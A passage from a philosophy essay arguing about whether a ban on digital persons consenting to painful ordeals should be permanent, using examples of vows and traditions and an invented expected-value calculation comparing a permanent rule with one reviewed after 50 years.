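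She would also lose part of what she shares with living humans. Suppose the human Nora makes a vow the night before a clinic copies her. The next morning, two women remember making the same vow, but only the human may legally keep it. If Colm's daughter later undertakes an ordeal of her own, her digital aunt can wait at the end with a blanket but can't join her.

An abolitionist can reply that traditions survive the loss of their most painful parts. Some Indian villages kept their festivals after they replaced the hooks with ropes. We can understand Pushkin's stories about duels without fighting any, and understanding them better would not justify bringing back duelling. Digital persons could also begin their own traditions, perhaps better suited to people who can copy themselves. The old traditions will continue too, as long as humans go on climbing and keeping vows.

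This reply is convincing about most traditions. But at least some of the people who gave up painful customs could later change their minds, as the Lakota did about piercing, while digital persons never could. The traditions would also be less safe if most humans eventually became digital, a possibility raised in Caviola and Saad's survey. The ban would then apply to nearly everyone who might have continued them.

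### The cost of a permanent mistake

Legislators are sometimes wrong about other people's suffering. Canada's ban on wounding in ceremonies lasted 56 years before Parliament dropped it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes technologies that could make a bad law much harder to repeal. Governments might use AI systems to keep enforcing treaties after every party regretted them, or replace their officials with copies of one perfectly loyal AI.

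An invented calculation shows what permanence could cost. Suppose lawmakers are 90 per cent confident that refusing all consent does good worth 10 a year, because it protects people from fake consent. They think there is a 10 per cent chance that it does harm worth 30 a year, because chosen suffering turns out to matter more than they believed. The expected benefit is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 a year,

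so the refusal looks sensible. Over a thousand years, a permanent rule is worth 6,000. Now suppose that they review the rule after 50 years, that the review always reaches the right answer, and that they keep the rule only if it does good. This is worth

50 × 6 + 950 × 0.9 × 10 = 8,850.

Permanence therefore costs 2,850, even though the lawmakers were probably right to begin with.

Abolitionists reply that reviews can go wrong. Lobbyists for companies that profit from suffering might persuade a later government to abandon a good rule. In this example, permanence is better if the review would wrongly abandon a good rule more than a third of the time. If the rule prevents torture on an enormous scale, and so does good worth 1,000 a year, permanence is better once the chance of that error exceeds one in 300. So the worse the suffering a ban prevents, the less it makes sense to risk a review.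 This is the best argument for permanence, and someone who expects billions of digital minds could reasonably find it decisive.

But the calculation assumes that a wrong repeal would last for ever, when a later government might correct it. It also assumes that the reviewers must either keep the rule or drop it for everyone. They could instead let a few volunteers like Nora attempt an ordeal after independent interviews, with no copying and the right to stop at any time. If the trial went badly, a few people would have suffered for a few days.

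A trial would also provide evidence no one could collect under a permanent ban. After a century without ordeals, digital persons might sincerely say they didn't miss them, but most would never have had the chance to try one. Pearce could fairly answer that humans are just as ignorant about life without suffering, and that their attachment to suffering is no better informed. Mill's answer to both kinds of ignorance was to let people try different ways of living and see how they turn out. Under the absolute ban, digital persons could try a life without intense suffering but never compare it with the alternative.
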